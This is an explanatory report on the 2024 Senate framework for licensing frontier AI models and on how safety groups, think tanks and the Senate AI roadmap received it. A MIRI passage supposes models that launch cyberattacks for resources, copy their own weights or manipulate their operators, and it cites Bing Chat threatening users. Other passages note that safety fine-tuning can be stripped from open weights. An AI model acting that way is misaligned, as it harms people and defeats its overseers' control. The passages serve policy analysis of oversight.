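# How industry, think tanks and advocates received Mitt Romney's 2024 frontier AI framework

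## What the four senators proposed in April 2024

The "Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks" proposes federal oversight of the most powerful artificial intelligence models in the United States. Four senators published it on 16 April 2024: the Republicans Mitt Romney of Utah and Jerry Moran of Kansas, the Democrat Jack Reed of Rhode Island, and Angus King of Maine, an independent. A company that built one of the largest future models would need a federal licence before releasing it. The senators aimed only to keep such models from helping anyone develop biological, chemical, cyber or nuclear weapons.

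The framework was a short outline that accompanied a letter, with no legal force. A bill followed only in December 2024. In the months between, AI safety groups, companies, free-market groups and policy experts argued over whether licensing was the right tool and whether the senators had focused on the right dangers.

Romney, the Republican presidential candidate in 2012, was the best known of the four and close to retirement. He was also the senior Republican on a Senate subcommittee on emerging threats. Angus King's background was in cyber defence and nuclear forces. According to his office, in *King, Colleagues Unveil Bipartisan Framework to Identify, Minimize Artificial Intelligence Risks* (2024), he co-chaired the Cyberspace Solarium Commission, which developed a national strategy against cyber attacks, and chaired the Armed Services subcommittee on Strategic Forces.

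### The debate the senators joined

Two senators had already proposed licensing AI developers. Inside Privacy (2023) reported that on 8 September 2023 Senators Richard Blumenthal, a Democrat, and Josh Hawley, a Republican, announced an outline for AI legislation that began with a licensing regime under an independent oversight body. The text from Blumenthal's office covers developers of "sophisticated general-purpose A.I. models", such as GPT-4, and of models for high-risk uses such as facial recognition. To hold a licence, a developer would have to run programmes for risk management, testing before deployment, data governance and the reporting of harmful incidents. The oversight body could audit applicants. The outline also deals with legal liability, export controls, transparency and the protection of children. It would therefore have licensed the developers of models already on the market,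 to address a wide range of harms, while Romney and his colleagues kept the licence but dropped most of the outline's other provisions.

Eleven days after that announcement, Romney's subcommittee held a hearing on threats from advanced technology. In the transcript, the U.S. Senate's *Advanced Technology* (2023), he puts himself "in the camp of being more terrified about AI" and goes through remedies he had heard in briefings, including an international agreement, a new federal agency, a trial period in which experts test a model before its release, and some way of tracking powerful chips. He was unsure whether tracking chips was realistic. He also doubted that senators could work out safeguards for each stage of AI development by themselves. He told the witnesses that if he were running the country as a chief executive, he would first decide whom to put in charge.

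One of those witnesses was Jeff Alstott of the RAND Corporation, a non-profit research organisation that does much of its work for the US government. In his written testimony, *Preparing the Federal Response to Advanced Technologies*, Alstott (2023) argued for oversight of the hardware, the training of the model, and its release. He suggested that security rules might begin at 10^26 operations. He also wanted an independent assessment of each large model, like the Federal Aviation Administration's reviews of rocket launches.

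Much of this reappears in the framework seven months later. In their U.S. Senate (2024) letter, the senators cite Alstott's testimony on the danger and on the government's lack of authority to deal with it. They do not credit him with the design, so his influence on it is an inference, though a fairly safe one. The framework has a single checkpoint, at release, whereas Alstott also wanted assessments before and during training and thought the government could hold back the further development of an unsafe model.

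The government had by then already adopted 10^26 as a threshold for training compute, the total number of arithmetic operations used to train a model. President Biden's Executive Order 14110, of 30 October 2023, required companies to report to the government on models above that threshold. Developers had to describe their training plans, how they protected the model's weights (the numerical parameters that determine what it produces) and the results of red-team tests, in which testers try to elicit harmful behaviour (Federal Register, 2023). For models trained mainly on biological sequence data, the threshold was a thousand times lower, at 10^23. Both thresholds were to apply until the Commerce Department defined its own criteria.

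Owners of very large computing clusters had to report as well, from a theoretical capacity of 10^20 operations per second. A cluster of exactly that size, running flat out, would reach 10^26 operations in a million seconds, or a little under twelve days. (Real training runs fall short of the theoretical maximum and take longer.)

These reporting duties gave the government information but no power to stop a release. They were also easy to undo, and President Trump revoked the order on 20 January 2025 (White House, 2025). The four senators had asked Congress for a "permanent framework", which only a statute could provide.

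They addressed that request to Majority Leader Chuck Schumer and Senators Mike Rounds, Martin Heinrich and Todd Young. In the autumn of 2023, these four had hosted the AI Insight Forums, a series of private sessions with outside experts to educate senators about AI. Fortune (2023) counted nine sessions and 165 guests. *US Senate AI ‘Insight Forum’ Tracker* (Miller, 2023) reports that Schumer opened the eighth, on "doomsday scenarios", by asking the seventeen participants for their "p(doom)", the probability they gave to AI ending in catastrophe. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who took part, told Miller that a number of people had answered zero, and that these were almost exactly the people with money in the industry. After the last session, Rounds said it was time for the Senate's committees to step in. The hosts were still working on their own plan when the letter from Romney's group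 arrived.

### Which models and which dangers

The framework applies to "frontier models". In general use the phrase means the most capable models of the day, but the senators gave it a tighter definition with two conditions, and a model must meet both:

- Its training used more than 10^26 operations.
- It is either a broadly capable, general-purpose model that can do many kinds of task, or a model intended for bioengineering, chemical engineering, cybersecurity or nuclear development.

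The first condition excluded practically every model that existed at the time. Senator Jack Reed's office, in *Romney, Reed, Moran, King Unveil Framework to Mitigate Extreme AI Risks*, described the covered models as ones "that are still yet to be developed". Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a dataset of notable models, estimates that the first one in it to pass 10^26 operations was xAI's Grok-3, released in February 2025. Its extrapolation gives around 30 such models by the start of 2027 and more than 200 by the start of 2030. The senators expected growth of this sort and wanted regular reviews of the threshold.

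Because both conditions must hold, the framework is in one respect looser than the executive order. A specialised biology model trained with 10^24 operations would have exceeded the order's lower threshold for biological data, but it falls outside the framework, even though biological weapons come first on the senators' list of dangers.

The four risks on that list, which the senators call extreme, are the development of biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear weapons. The senators spend most of the letter arguing that these risks deserve a law. They cite warnings from the Defense and State Departments, the intelligence agencies and the FBI, along with early research on whether chatbots could help someone plan a biological attack. They concede that a dedicated person can already find much of this information online, but they worry about a single tool that gathers it and answers simple questions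 from people with no training. One of their examples is a test in which a chatbot gave instructions for a dirty bomb, a device that scatters radioactive material with ordinary explosives. It is unclear whether the framework would cover a dirty bomb, since its list includes nuclear weapons but leaves out radiological ones, which the executive order had included.

All four dangers involve a person who wants to do harm and a model that makes it easier. The senators did not list model autonomy risk, meaning harm that comes from a model's own behaviour when its users intend none. Alstott had told the subcommittee about AI systems that behave in unsafe and unanticipated ways, and the executive order called for developers' test results on self-replication. The senators also left fraud, bias, disinformation, privacy and lost jobs off the list, but they mentioned each of these problems in the letter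 and described their framework as an addition to proposals on other risks, not a replacement for them.

### One model on its way to release

If a company planned a general-purpose chatbot and expected to use 3 × 10^26 operations to train it, the model would meet both conditions, so the framework would apply from the start.

The first duties would fall on the firms that sell or rent the company the enormous number of chips it needs. They would have to report the deal to the oversight entity, the federal body that would run the system. They would also have to know who the customer is and vet it, with particular care if it is foreign. The senators suggested using the executive order's threshold for what counts as a large amount of hardware. However, the framework would make suppliers report, whereas the order required reports from the owners of large clusters.

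At the next stage, development, the company must notify the oversight entity before it starts training a frontier model. It must also build in safeguards against the four risks and meet cybersecurity standards to keep anyone from stealing the model or leaking it early. The senators wrote that developers "could" have to report on the steps they had taken, but used "would" for the other duties. The text doesn't let the oversight entity refuse at this stage, so the company can start training once it has given notice.

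A company needs permission only at the third stage, when it must have the model evaluated and obtain a licence from the oversight entity before release. The evaluation covers only whether the safeguards against the four risks are sufficient. It would give no grounds for withholding a licence because a chatbot was biased or mishandled private data.

| Stage | Who has the duty | What the duty is | Is permission needed? |
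|---|---|---|---|
| Hardware | Sellers and renters of large computing capacity | Report large purchases or use, and vet customers | No |
| Development | The developer | Give notice before training, build in safeguards, secure the model | No |
| Release | The developer | Pass an evaluation on the four risks | Yes, a licence |

The licence comes in tiers, which decide how widely the company may share its model. A low-risk model could get a licence for open-source deployment, which lets anyone download and modify it. For a riskier model, the licence might allow only limited public use, or only sales to vetted customers. The tiers matter most for open release because it is so hard to reverse. As Alstott had pointed out at the hearing, once a developer publishes a whole model online, its spread "essentially cannot be stopped". The senators did not say how much risk belongs in each tier or describe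 a tier for a model too dangerous to release at all, although requiring a licence implies that it can be refused.

Readers soon confused permission with notice. The Center for AI Safety's *AI Safety Newsletter #34*, published later that April, said the framework would require licences for training large models, owning large stocks of computing hardware and deploying models. The text requires a licence only for deployment. A training licence would let the government prevent a model from existing, whereas a deployment licence lets it act only after the company has paid to train the model and has it on its servers, where someone might steal it or the company might use it internally. The framework's cybersecurity standards address theft, but internal use appears to need no licence.

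The senators left much else for later. The Utah news outlet KSL observed in *Mitt Romney, senators release proposal to limit potential risk of artificial intelligence* that the letter "contains few specifics". It includes no test that a model must pass, no deadline for a decision, no appeal and no penalty for releasing a model without a licence. A developer could not work out from the text what compliance would cost or how long a launch might be delayed.

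### Who would grant the licences

Romney's question at the hearing had been whom to put in charge. The framework does not settle it, and offers Congress four candidates:

- **A new interagency body.** The senators suggested the Committee on Foreign Investment in the United States as the pattern. In that committee several departments together review foreign investments in American businesses for national security risks.
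- **The Department of Commerce.** It could use two of its existing parts, the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which writes technical standards, and the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces export controls.
- **The Department of Energy.** It oversees the National Laboratories, knows high-performance computing and has long experience with classified information.
- **A new agency.** The argument for this one is that frontier models pose risks that no existing agency clearly covers.

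Alstott had given Romney a similar list at the U.S. Senate hearing: an independent agency, Commerce, Energy or the Department of Homeland Security. Romney had been doubtful about Homeland Security because it already had so much to do, and the senators replaced it with the interagency body.

Whichever body Congress chose, the senators wanted its staff to include skilled AI scientists and engineers, along with specialists in biological, chemical, cyber and nuclear security, who could come on loan from other parts of the government. Gregory Allen of the Center for Strategic and International Studies, another witness at the hearing, had described a "dramatic shortage" of AI talent in government. The oversight entity would also study new risks and report on them to Congress, which could then extend the framework beyond the four dangers it covered.

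### What the senators asked for in return

The senators seem to have expected critics to say that licensing would protect big companies and slow the country down. They wrote in their letter that the American AI industry must be able to keep an advantage over foreign adversaries, and that new requirements must "not bar new entrants". The only mechanism they proposed for either aim was the high compute threshold, which would exempt small developers. A new company training a frontier model would face the same evaluation as an established one.

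The senators presented their proposals as unfinished. The letter was "an attempt to start a dialogue", and MeriTalk, a trade publication on government technology, called the document a "discussion framework" and noted that it was not yet legislation. Moran and Romney used similar language in the joint press release. Senator Jack Reed's office invited "stakeholders and the public" to send responses to an email address at Romney's office by 17 May 2024. That left a month for comment, and Schumer's group published its own roadmap for AI policy two days before the deadline.

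## The first responses: support, requested changes and objections to licensing

Few public responses addressed the framework itself. Two AI safety groups welcomed it, and a trade publication gathered comments from three outside experts. Free-market groups opposed AI licensing during the same period, but they were criticizing other proposals or licensing in general.

### Praise from the Center for AI Safety

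In its April newsletter, the Center for AI Safety, a non-profit concerned with catastrophic risks from AI, wrote that the framework "would establish serious safeguards" and called it a reference point for strong regulation. The newsletter overstated what would need a licence, so some of its praise was for a tougher proposal than the senators had made.

The same issue opened with a story that helps explain why the group was keen on binding rules. In November 2023 the British prime minister, Rishi Sunak, had announced that leading AI companies would work with governments to test new models before release. Politico had since reported that OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta had not given Britain's AI Safety Institute access to their models before deployment, and that only Google DeepMind had. Jack Clark, a co-founder of Anthropic, called such testing "a nice idea but very difficult to implement". The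 Center for AI Safety concluded that companies would not keep safety commitments that conflicted with their business interests, and that the law should make those commitments binding.

A licence would do that for one kind of test, but it would not make the testing easier. If Clark was right about how difficult the testing is, a legal requirement would delay each release until someone had worked out how to do it.

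### Harm without a malicious user

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a Berkeley non-profit that studies the dangers of AI systems smarter than humans, wrote to Romney's office on 17 May, the last day for comments. MIRI sees a significant chance that developing such systems will threaten humanity's existence. The letter from its technical governance team, *Re: Framework to Mitigate AI-Enabled Extreme Risks* (2024), praised the senators for confronting extreme risks directly and for stressing international coordination, and called the framework "an excellent first step".

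MIRI's main objection was that the framework's list of dangers left out model autonomy risk. It gave a mild real-life example from 2023, when Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened some users, which Microsoft had neither intended nor foreseen. MIRI expected such failures to do more damage as models grew more capable and acted with more autonomy. A model might launch a cyberattack to get more resources, copy its own weights to a less secure location, or manipulate the people operating it. OpenAI and Anthropic had already promised to monitor for such behaviour, so on this point MIRI was asking the senators to make a voluntary practice compulsory.

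Adding the risk of a model misbehaving on its own would change when a regulator has to check it. A check before release makes sense for misuse, because terrorists can't use the model before then unless someone steals it. But a model could misbehave on its own during training or while the company's staff are using it internally. MIRI therefore asked for evaluations from the training stage onward. It did not ask for a training licence or say what should happen if a model failed an evaluation halfway through training.

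MIRI acknowledged that these evaluations would be hard. To test for misuse, evaluators ask experts which actions would be most dangerous, then check whether the model can carry them out, alone or with a non-expert's help. To test for autonomy, they must establish everything the model can do, and there is no settled scientific method for knowing when a test has revealed all of its capabilities. MIRI saw this difficulty as a reason to do the research sooner.

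MIRI's point that the framework leaves out autonomy risk seems right to the extent that one takes that risk seriously, but adding it would make the framework broader. Nobody can yet measure this danger well, so if Congress included it in a licensing law, officials would have more discretion to refuse a licence and developers would find it harder to know what they had to prove.

The letter contained several smaller requests:

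- **Outside audits.** The framework requires an evaluation without saying who runs the tests. MIRI wrote that AI labs should not be "grading their own homework" and asked for external audits of both safety and security, by the oversight entity or another suitable organisation.
- **Security against the model itself.** Measures that stop thieves would at first also help to stop a model from copying itself elsewhere. MIRI thought current models were unlikely to manage this, but it wanted standards early because secure infrastructure takes time and money to build.
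- **No reliance on safety fine-tuning.** Developers fine-tune models, that is, train them further, so that they refuse dangerous requests. Anyone who holds the weights can cheaply undo this with more fine-tuning. MIRI therefore wanted regulators to treat a model intended for public download as if it had no such training.

The request about fine-tuning would greatly affect the framework's tiered licences, because the oversight entity would have to judge an open-weight model by what it can do after someone has removed its refusals. MIRI preferred safeguards such as monitoring users' prompts and the model's answers, which a developer can do only while it controls access to the model. A powerful open-weight model would therefore have trouble qualifying for the open-source tier.

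### How long a compute threshold lasts

MIRI also argued that the framework's threshold would become too lax if nobody changed it. Developers keep finding more efficient training methods, so the compute needed to reach a given level of capability falls. MIRI put the halving time at about eight months. On that assumption, a capability that took 10^26 operations in April 2024 would take, *t* months later:

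10^26 × 2^(−*t*/8) operations

The compute requirement falls to 5 × 10^25 by December 2024, 2.5 × 10^25 by August 2025 and 1.25 × 10^25 by April 2026. After 32 months, in December 2026, it is about 6 × 10^24. A developer could then use a sixteenth of the compute to produce a model as capable as those the senators had worried about, and would not have to notify the oversight entity or apply for a licence.

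The eight-month figure is an estimate from early 2024. *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, a 2025 law journal article, cites research that puts the halving time at nine months, which would leave the requirement at about 8.5 × 10^24 after 32 months. That research may not be more recent than the eight-month estimate. The Center for AI Safety's newsletter mentioned an estimate from the Center for a New American Security, a think tank, that the cost of training a system of given capability falls about a thousandfold in five years. That works out at a halving every six months, but the rates aren't directly comparable because cost also falls when chips get cheaper.

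Developers can also improve a model after its main training run. According to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, many such techniques help as much as a fivefold increase in training compute would, and some help more than a twentyfold increase. With a fivefold gain, a model trained on 2 × 10^25 operations could match one trained on 10^26, so it matters which operations are counted. Most estimates include only the final run of pre-training, when the model learns from its main body of data, whereas the European Union's AI Act also counts later work such as fine-tuning. The senators did not say which method they intended.

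They had, however, asked for regular reviews of the threshold. MIRI wanted a regulator with the authority to change the threshold quickly, and an expectation that it would usually go down. But as more models exceed 10^26, a regulator that wanted to cover only a handful of developers would have to raise it. The framework leaves open who would make that choice.

MIRI ideally wanted to replace compute with direct measures of capability, but nobody knows exactly what a model can do until it exists, and the framework's duty to notify begins before training. Other groups have suggested ways to avoid relying on a single number. *Implementing the Senate AI Roadmap* (2024), from the Future of Life Institute, another AI safety group, proposed several triggers, any one of which would require an independent audit and a licence. Its examples were 10^25 operations, 100 billion parameters, 2 trillion tokens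 (small chunks of text) of training data, or a certain score on a test. These triggers would cover far more models than the senators' definition.

More recently, Americans for Responsible Innovation's *Letter to White House Guidance on Oversight of AI Models* (2026) argued for setting thresholds in dollars, on the grounds that capability increasingly comes from the compute and software around a model as well as from the model itself. The group also expects a spending threshold to spare small developers. Neither proposal was a response to the four senators, but both are relevant to the weakness that MIRI had pointed out to them.

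### Doubts about scope and agencies

The most direct criticism of the framework appeared in *Proposed Federal AI Oversight Plan Faces Hurdles, Experts Say*, an article in the payments and technology trade publication PYMNTS. Most of the criticism came from Nicholas Reese, a professor at New York University's Center for Global Affairs.

Reese expected the senators to struggle to define which kinds of AI and which uses they meant to cover. That is a fair worry about AI regulation in general, but the framework is more specific than the remark suggests. It starts with an amount of compute, and for general-purpose models the intended use does not matter. It is vague about what terms such as "broadly-capable" mean and about when a developer "intended" a model for bioengineering.

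Reese's point about legal powers was stronger. He told PYMNTS that the Commerce Department and its standards institute, NIST, "are not set up as 'oversight' agencies" and that Congress would have to change their authority by statute. The senators already wanted a statute, and they had paired NIST with the Bureau of Industry and Security, which has enforcement experience. But their statement that the Commerce option "could leverage" the two bodies understated how much new authority would be needed, since neither had the power to stop an American company from releasing a chatbot in the United States.

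Reese called a new agency "an extreme step" that would add a layer of approval when the Defense Department and the intelligence agencies adopt AI. A new agency was only one of the senators' four options, and they proposed to license developers, not government users. But they did not exempt models built for the military, and a delivery to the Pentagon might count as deployment to a vetted customer. A bill could settle this objection with a clause about government use.

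His own choice was the Department of Homeland Security's office for countering weapons of mass destruction, whose staff already know about biological, chemical and nuclear threats. The office is a less obvious fit for the framework's cyber risk, and Romney already had doubts about the department.

The other two experts worked for cybersecurity companies. Jon Clay, vice president of threat intelligence at Trend Micro, opposed both heavy restrictions and a "total hands-off approach". He would accept oversight that slows a technology if it poses a material threat to humanity or critical infrastructure, which is close to the senators' reason for addressing only extreme risks. But he warned that other countries were moving quickly and that the United States should not hold back its own development. He also thought the present danger was mostly phishing, deepfakes and misinformation, much of which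 the framework would not cover.

Daniel Christman, a co-founder of Cranium, was the most favourable of the three. He said that people had repeatedly got around the safeguards on widely available language models, in some cases to obtain instructions for harmful devices. He wanted strict but adaptable rules in place before the misuse grew worse. His evidence supports the case for government evaluations, but it also raises MIRI's question of what a "sufficient" safeguard would be if users can so easily get past the existing ones.

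### The free-market case against licensing

The main free-market arguments predated the framework. Americans for Prosperity, an advocacy group for limited government, published *Congress should not create Sam Altman’s regulatory moat for AI* in response to the May 2023 Senate hearing at which Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, supported licensing. In September 2023, Jennifer Huddleston of the Cato Institute, a libertarian think tank, attacked the Blumenthal-Hawley plan in Reason's *Harsh AI Regulation From Congress Imperils Innovation*. In early 2024, Adam Thierer, a senior fellow at the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, criticised President Biden's executive order before a House subcommittee.

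On 6 May 2024, in the middle of the senators' comment period, the R Street Institute and 13 other organisations, including Americans for Prosperity and the Competitive Enterprise Institute, warned in *A Pro-Innovation Framework for Artificial Intelligence (AI)* (2024) that "restrictive regulatory and licensing regimes" could stifle AI. This was the nearest thing to a reply to Romney's framework. The organisations were writing to the leaders of the House task force on AI rather than to Romney, and they did not name his framework, though they may have had it in mind.

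Several other groups that often comment on technology law seem to have published nothing about the framework by name: NetChoice, TechNet, Chamber of Progress, the Cato Institute, the Abundance Institute and Alliance for the Future. This is weak evidence of indifference, because the senators collected responses by email and a trade association or AI developer could have objected or offered support privately. The industry was divided on licensing in general. Huddleston's article in Reason complained that OpenAI and Microsoft supported it, while IBM opposed it.

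Although these critics were mostly writing about something else, their arguments can still serve as a test of the framework.

Americans for Prosperity argued that licensing protects incumbents because it creates compliance costs that a start-up cannot bear but a company with billions can. A small firm might also avoid growing large enough for the rules to apply. Huddleston added that established companies help to shape the requirements, and that start-ups may sell themselves to larger firms to avoid the burden of complying.

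This argument is much weaker against the framework. Its threshold is roughly five times the compute used for GPT-4, according to *The role of compute thresholds for AI governance*, so a firm that builds a small model or an application would need no licence. The argument still holds for a newcomer that wants to catch up with the leaders but has fewer lawyers. Firms would also still have an incentive to stay just below the threshold, and they give up less by doing so as training becomes more efficient.

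The framework could also affect small firms indirectly. Many build on open-weight models, and the tiered licences might keep the most capable of these off the market. The senators did not say whether someone who fine-tunes a covered model has made a new one that needs its own licence. SB 1047, a California bill from the same year, set the threshold for a new model at 3 × 10^25 operations of fine-tuning.

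**Slower innovation.** Thierer wanted AI developers to be free to act by default, rather than have new services treated as "guilty until proven innocent". The R Street coalition wanted Congress to use existing laws before writing new ones, and gave the example of AI fraud, which the Federal Trade Commission can already pursue. Fraud is a poor example because the framework doesn't cover it. The senators were concerned about a model that helps someone make a pathogen, and they had cited testimony that the government may lack the authority to respond. Punishing people afterwards would also be of limited use. In June, Roll Call's *Downplaying AI’s existential risks is a fatal error, some say* (2024) quoted Paul Scharre of the Center for a New American Security, who argued that waiting for concrete harm "will almost certainly result in regulation being too late".

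Thierer made a sharper objection when he advised Congress to regulate what AI systems do, not what goes into them. A compute threshold is a rule about inputs, but the framework uses it only to select models for scrutiny and then bases the licence on safeguards. The deeper disagreement is about whether the danger justifies any advance check. Thierer thought too much of the debate rested on science-fiction worst cases, while the senators relied on official warnings and early experiments. Anyone who finds that evidence weak will see too little benefit in licensing to justify the delay.

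(On one matter Thierer and the senators agreed. He noted that a new president can change an executive order "with the stroke of a pen", and he wanted Congress to provide something more stable.)

Americans for Prosperity feared that officials would use licences to control speech, and asked whether a conservative search engine's chatbot would get one. Under the framework, officials could not lawfully refuse a licence because of a chatbot's politics, but without a deadline for decisions, an unfriendly official could still make a company wait.

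Both Americans for Prosperity and the R Street coalition warned that restrictions at home would help China. The framework's high threshold does not address this concern, because the few models it covers are the ones with which American companies compete for the lead. How far the framework would set these companies back depends on how long an evaluation takes, which it does not specify. A review of a few weeks might matter little, but an open-ended one could matter a great deal, even though the senators said they wanted to keep the American advantage.

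### A voluntary alternative

Two days after the framework appeared, Democratic senators Maria Cantwell and John Hickenlooper and Republican senators Todd Young and Marsha Blackburn introduced the Future of AI Innovation Act. MeriTalk reported that the bill would formally establish the AI Safety Institute within NIST to write voluntary standards with industry and government agencies. It would also set up facilities for testing AI systems, offer prizes for private research, open up government data and create a coalition with allies on standards, but it would not require developers to get permission for anything.

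This was much closer to what the R Street coalition wanted, since the coalition had praised NIST's voluntary guidance as a better model than rules imposed in advance. The Center for Data Innovation (2024), a think tank that favours wider use of data and AI, called the bill "a refreshing example" of how to steer AI and urged Congress to pass it quickly. In its statement, the think tank mentioned safety mechanisms, research and public data but not Romney's framework, so its enthusiasm for voluntary standards does not amount to a rejection of his plan.

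AI safety groups also liked the bill, with reservations. In the Center for AI Policy's *CAIP Statement on the Release of the Future of AI Innovation Act* (2024), Jason Green-Lowe, executive director of the Washington advocacy group, welcomed the facilities for testing biological, cyber and nuclear threats but objected that the bill relied entirely on voluntary standards, which companies racing to be first to market would be tempted to ignore. The Center for AI Safety saw the bill as groundwork for later testing requirements. The two proposals could plausibly fit together this way, because a licensing body would need reliable tests before it could make decisions, and the bill would pay for developing them.

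Young, one of the bill's sponsors, also supported the voluntary approach. He was one of the four senators to whom Romney's group had addressed its letter, and so among the people it most needed to persuade.

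## The Senate's May 2024 AI roadmap and what it left out

Schumer, Rounds, Heinrich and Young, the four senators to whom Romney's group had addressed its letter, published their own plan on 15 May 2024, two days before comments on the framework closed. They called themselves the Bipartisan Senate AI Working Group. Their plan, *Driving U.S. Innovation in Artificial Intelligence*, lists areas where they saw agreement after their forums and suggests laws that the Senate's committees might write, but it contains no draft legislation.

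The roadmap is most specific about funding. The working group wanted federal spending on AI outside defence to reach at least $32 billion a year, a figure it took from the National Security Commission on Artificial Intelligence. On the risks of AI, the roadmap mostly encourages committees to "consider", "explore" or "investigate".

The roadmap mentions neither the framework nor licensing. It does cite the Future of AI Innovation Act, which Young and three colleagues introduced two days after the framework came out, so timing can't fully explain the omission. But the act was a formal bill, while the framework was an outline still open for comment. That difference may explain the omission as much as any disagreement does.

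### Testing, capabilities and weapons

The working group encourages companies to test their systems for potential harms and not to release any that "cannot meet industry standards", but it names nobody to check that they comply. It also asks committees to work out "what circumstances would warrant a requirement of pre-deployment evaluation", which is the closest the roadmap comes to the framework's licence. The senators accepted that the law might sometimes have to require an evaluation, but they did not say when, or what should happen to a model that fails. The law firm Davis Wright Tremaine, in *All-In on AI* (2024), read the passage as a call for "an analytical and legislative framework", though the senators had written only "analytical".

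Forum participants had disagreed about how to decide which systems need scrutiny. Some suggested technical measures such as training compute, and others suggested looking at how a system is used. Like MIRI, the working group preferred to judge systems by their capabilities. Such a rule could catch a dangerous biology model that falls below the framework's compute threshold. The senators suggested using "proxy metrics" where tests cannot yet measure capabilities directly. Training compute is the obvious candidate, so the roadmap doesn't rule out the framework's threshold.

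Melissa Hopkins, a policy adviser at the Johns Hopkins Center for Health Security, welcomed the senators' preference for capabilities. She expected it to let much work in AI and biotechnology continue "unencumbered", as Frazier (2024) reported in *The Road to Regulating AI*. She regretted only that the senators had not asked Congress to clarify who is liable for models with certain biological capabilities.

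The roadmap's only recommendation on open and closed models is that committees study the consequences of different ways of releasing a model, from fully closed to fully open-source. The framework had already proposed tiered licences as an answer.

The working group shared the framework's concern about weapons but mainly proposed funding to address it. It wanted money for several departments to assess and reduce chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear threats that AI makes worse, for tools to evaluate models at the National Nuclear Security Administration, and for safeguards against dangerous synthetic pathogens. Unlike the framework, it included radiological weapons. All of this work would fall to government agencies, and developers would have no new duties.

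Two other ideas could restrict a model more severely than a licence would. The working group asked committees to work out when, if ever, the government should put export controls on powerful AI systems. It also asked when a system would be so dangerous in an adversary's hands that the government should classify it, much as the Energy Department treats nuclear secrets. A company could hardly sell a classified model to the public. Matt Mittelsteadt of the Mercatus Center, a free-market research centre at George Mason University, objected to both ideas as responses to "overhyped, unempirical apocalyptic risks". Miller and Hendrix (2024) include his comment in their collection of reactions, *US Senate AI Report Meets Mostly Disappointment, Condemnation*.

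The roadmap also touches on a subject the framework avoids, artificial general intelligence (AGI), usually understood as AI that matches human abilities across the board. The senators asked committees to define AGI, estimate how likely it is and how great its risks would be, and then develop a policy framework. Here too, the senators proposed no rules of their own. Roll Call counted just one mention of existential risk in the roadmap and its accompanying material, a remark that some forum participants were "quite concerned" about severe harm, though the introduction also refers to "potential doomsday scenarios".

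### The two documents side by side

| | The framework | The roadmap |
|---|---|---|
| Scope | Four weapons-related dangers from a few future models | Most of AI policy, including research, jobs, elections, privacy and defence |
| How to select models | More than 10^26 operations, plus a test of purpose or breadth | Left to committees, with a preference for capabilities |
| Binding force | Proposes legal duties, including a licence before release | Encourages companies to test, and asks when a law should require it |
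| Overseer | One federal oversight entity | No single body |
| Next step | Public comments, then a bill | Committees write their own bills |

Neither document had legal force, but they differed in what they wanted Congress to do. Romney's group had chosen a policy tool and wanted help with the details, while Schumer's group had not yet chosen one. Schumer's group suggested a centre through which AI companies and the government could share information about risks, but it only asked committees to explore whether one was needed.

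The two groups had drawn on some of the same evidence. The framework letter, published by the Office of Senator Jack Reed (2024), cites a statement on AI and biological weapons that Rocco Casagrande of the research firm Gryphon Scientific had submitted to the working group's forum on AI risks. The working group had therefore heard at least part of the case for the framework before Romney's group wrote to it.

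### Critics who wanted binding rules

Jason Green-Lowe of the Center for AI Policy published *The Senate's AI Roadmap to Nowhere* (2024) the day after the roadmap came out. He complained that after a year of listening sessions the Senate's leaders had no draft legislation and had "merely urged Congress to 'analyze' AI risks". He wanted Congress to take up his group's model bill, the Responsible Advanced AI Act, which would create an office with the technical staff and authority to collect information about dangerous capabilities and prepare to intervene. Green-Lowe didn't mention Romney's framework, although its oversight entity would have done similar work.

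The Future of Life Institute was more polite at first. In *FLI Statement on Senate AI Roadmap*, its president, Max Tegmark (2024), applauded the senators for recognising the risks of AGI but said the United States was far behind Europe. He asked for "commonsense regulation" without mentioning licensing.

The Future of Life Institute asked Congress, in a paper of 17 June, to license the most advanced general-purpose systems. It also found the working group's approach inconsistent. The four senators had come together because AI did not fit neatly into any one committee's jurisdiction, yet after a year they were handing most of the work back to the committees. The institute feared that this would delay legislation until it was too late, especially with an election in November.

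The paper also objects to the roadmap's proposal for case-by-case requirements on high-risk uses. That approach suits a system built only for financial forecasting, which financial regulators can oversee, but it works badly for a model used in schools, hospitals and the armed forces, because nobody can easily tell which rules and regulator apply. The Future of Life Institute therefore wanted one central authority, which could start inside the Energy or Commerce Department and become more independent later. Romney's framework listed both departments as candidates.

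However, its licence would be harder to obtain than the framework's. A developer would have to show that its system was safe, secure and of net benefit to the public, while the framework's evaluation covers only the four dangers. The net benefit test is so broad that it would invite the political disputes about a chatbot's opinions that Americans for Prosperity feared. The framework's narrower test is easier to defend on this point.

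The Center for AI Safety responded to the roadmap in *AI Safety Newsletter #36*, which was mainly about promises by companies. Sixteen companies, including OpenAI, Google and Meta, had just agreed at a summit in Seoul to set limits on severe risks and potentially to halt development if they could not stay within them. The center repeated its April argument that companies need binding rules rather than promises they can break. The same objection applies to the roadmap's request that companies hold back systems that fall short of industry standards.

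Miller and Hendrix found civil society groups almost uniformly negative about the roadmap, chiefly objecting that the senators had neglected discrimination, workers' rights and the power of large technology companies. Romney's framework would not have satisfied them either. The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the industry, was a partial exception. Its directors called the forums "a stalling tactic" and wanted companies to demonstrate that their products are safe before releasing them, which is close to the idea behind licensing.

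### Those who welcomed a lighter approach

Free-market groups saw the absence of licensing as one of the roadmap's merits. In *Charting a Bipartisan Course* (2024), the American Enterprise Institute, a conservative think tank, noted with approval that the senators had not endorsed research pauses, "expansive new regulatory schemes, or complex licensing systems". It also praised them for supporting "voluntary" auditing standards, but "voluntary" is the institute's word, and the roadmap leaves open whether audits would be compulsory.

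The Competitive Enterprise Institute, in *Senate AI Working Group's Roadmap Leaves Many Questions Unanswered*, cited Adam Thierer's observation that the senators had largely avoided a new AI regulator and mandatory licensing, and called this shift "a positive development". According to Miller and Hendrix, Todd O'Boyle of Chamber of Progress, a technology industry group, was also glad that the roadmap did not call for a "one-size-fits-all federal agency". None of these comments mentions Romney's framework, but its two central proposals were an oversight entity and a licence, so the groups would presumably have opposed it.

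Not everyone on that side was impressed by the document. In *Senate's AI Roadmap Released*, the libertarian magazine Reason called it "full of aspirations and empty of much actual content". Green-Lowe had said nearly the same thing.

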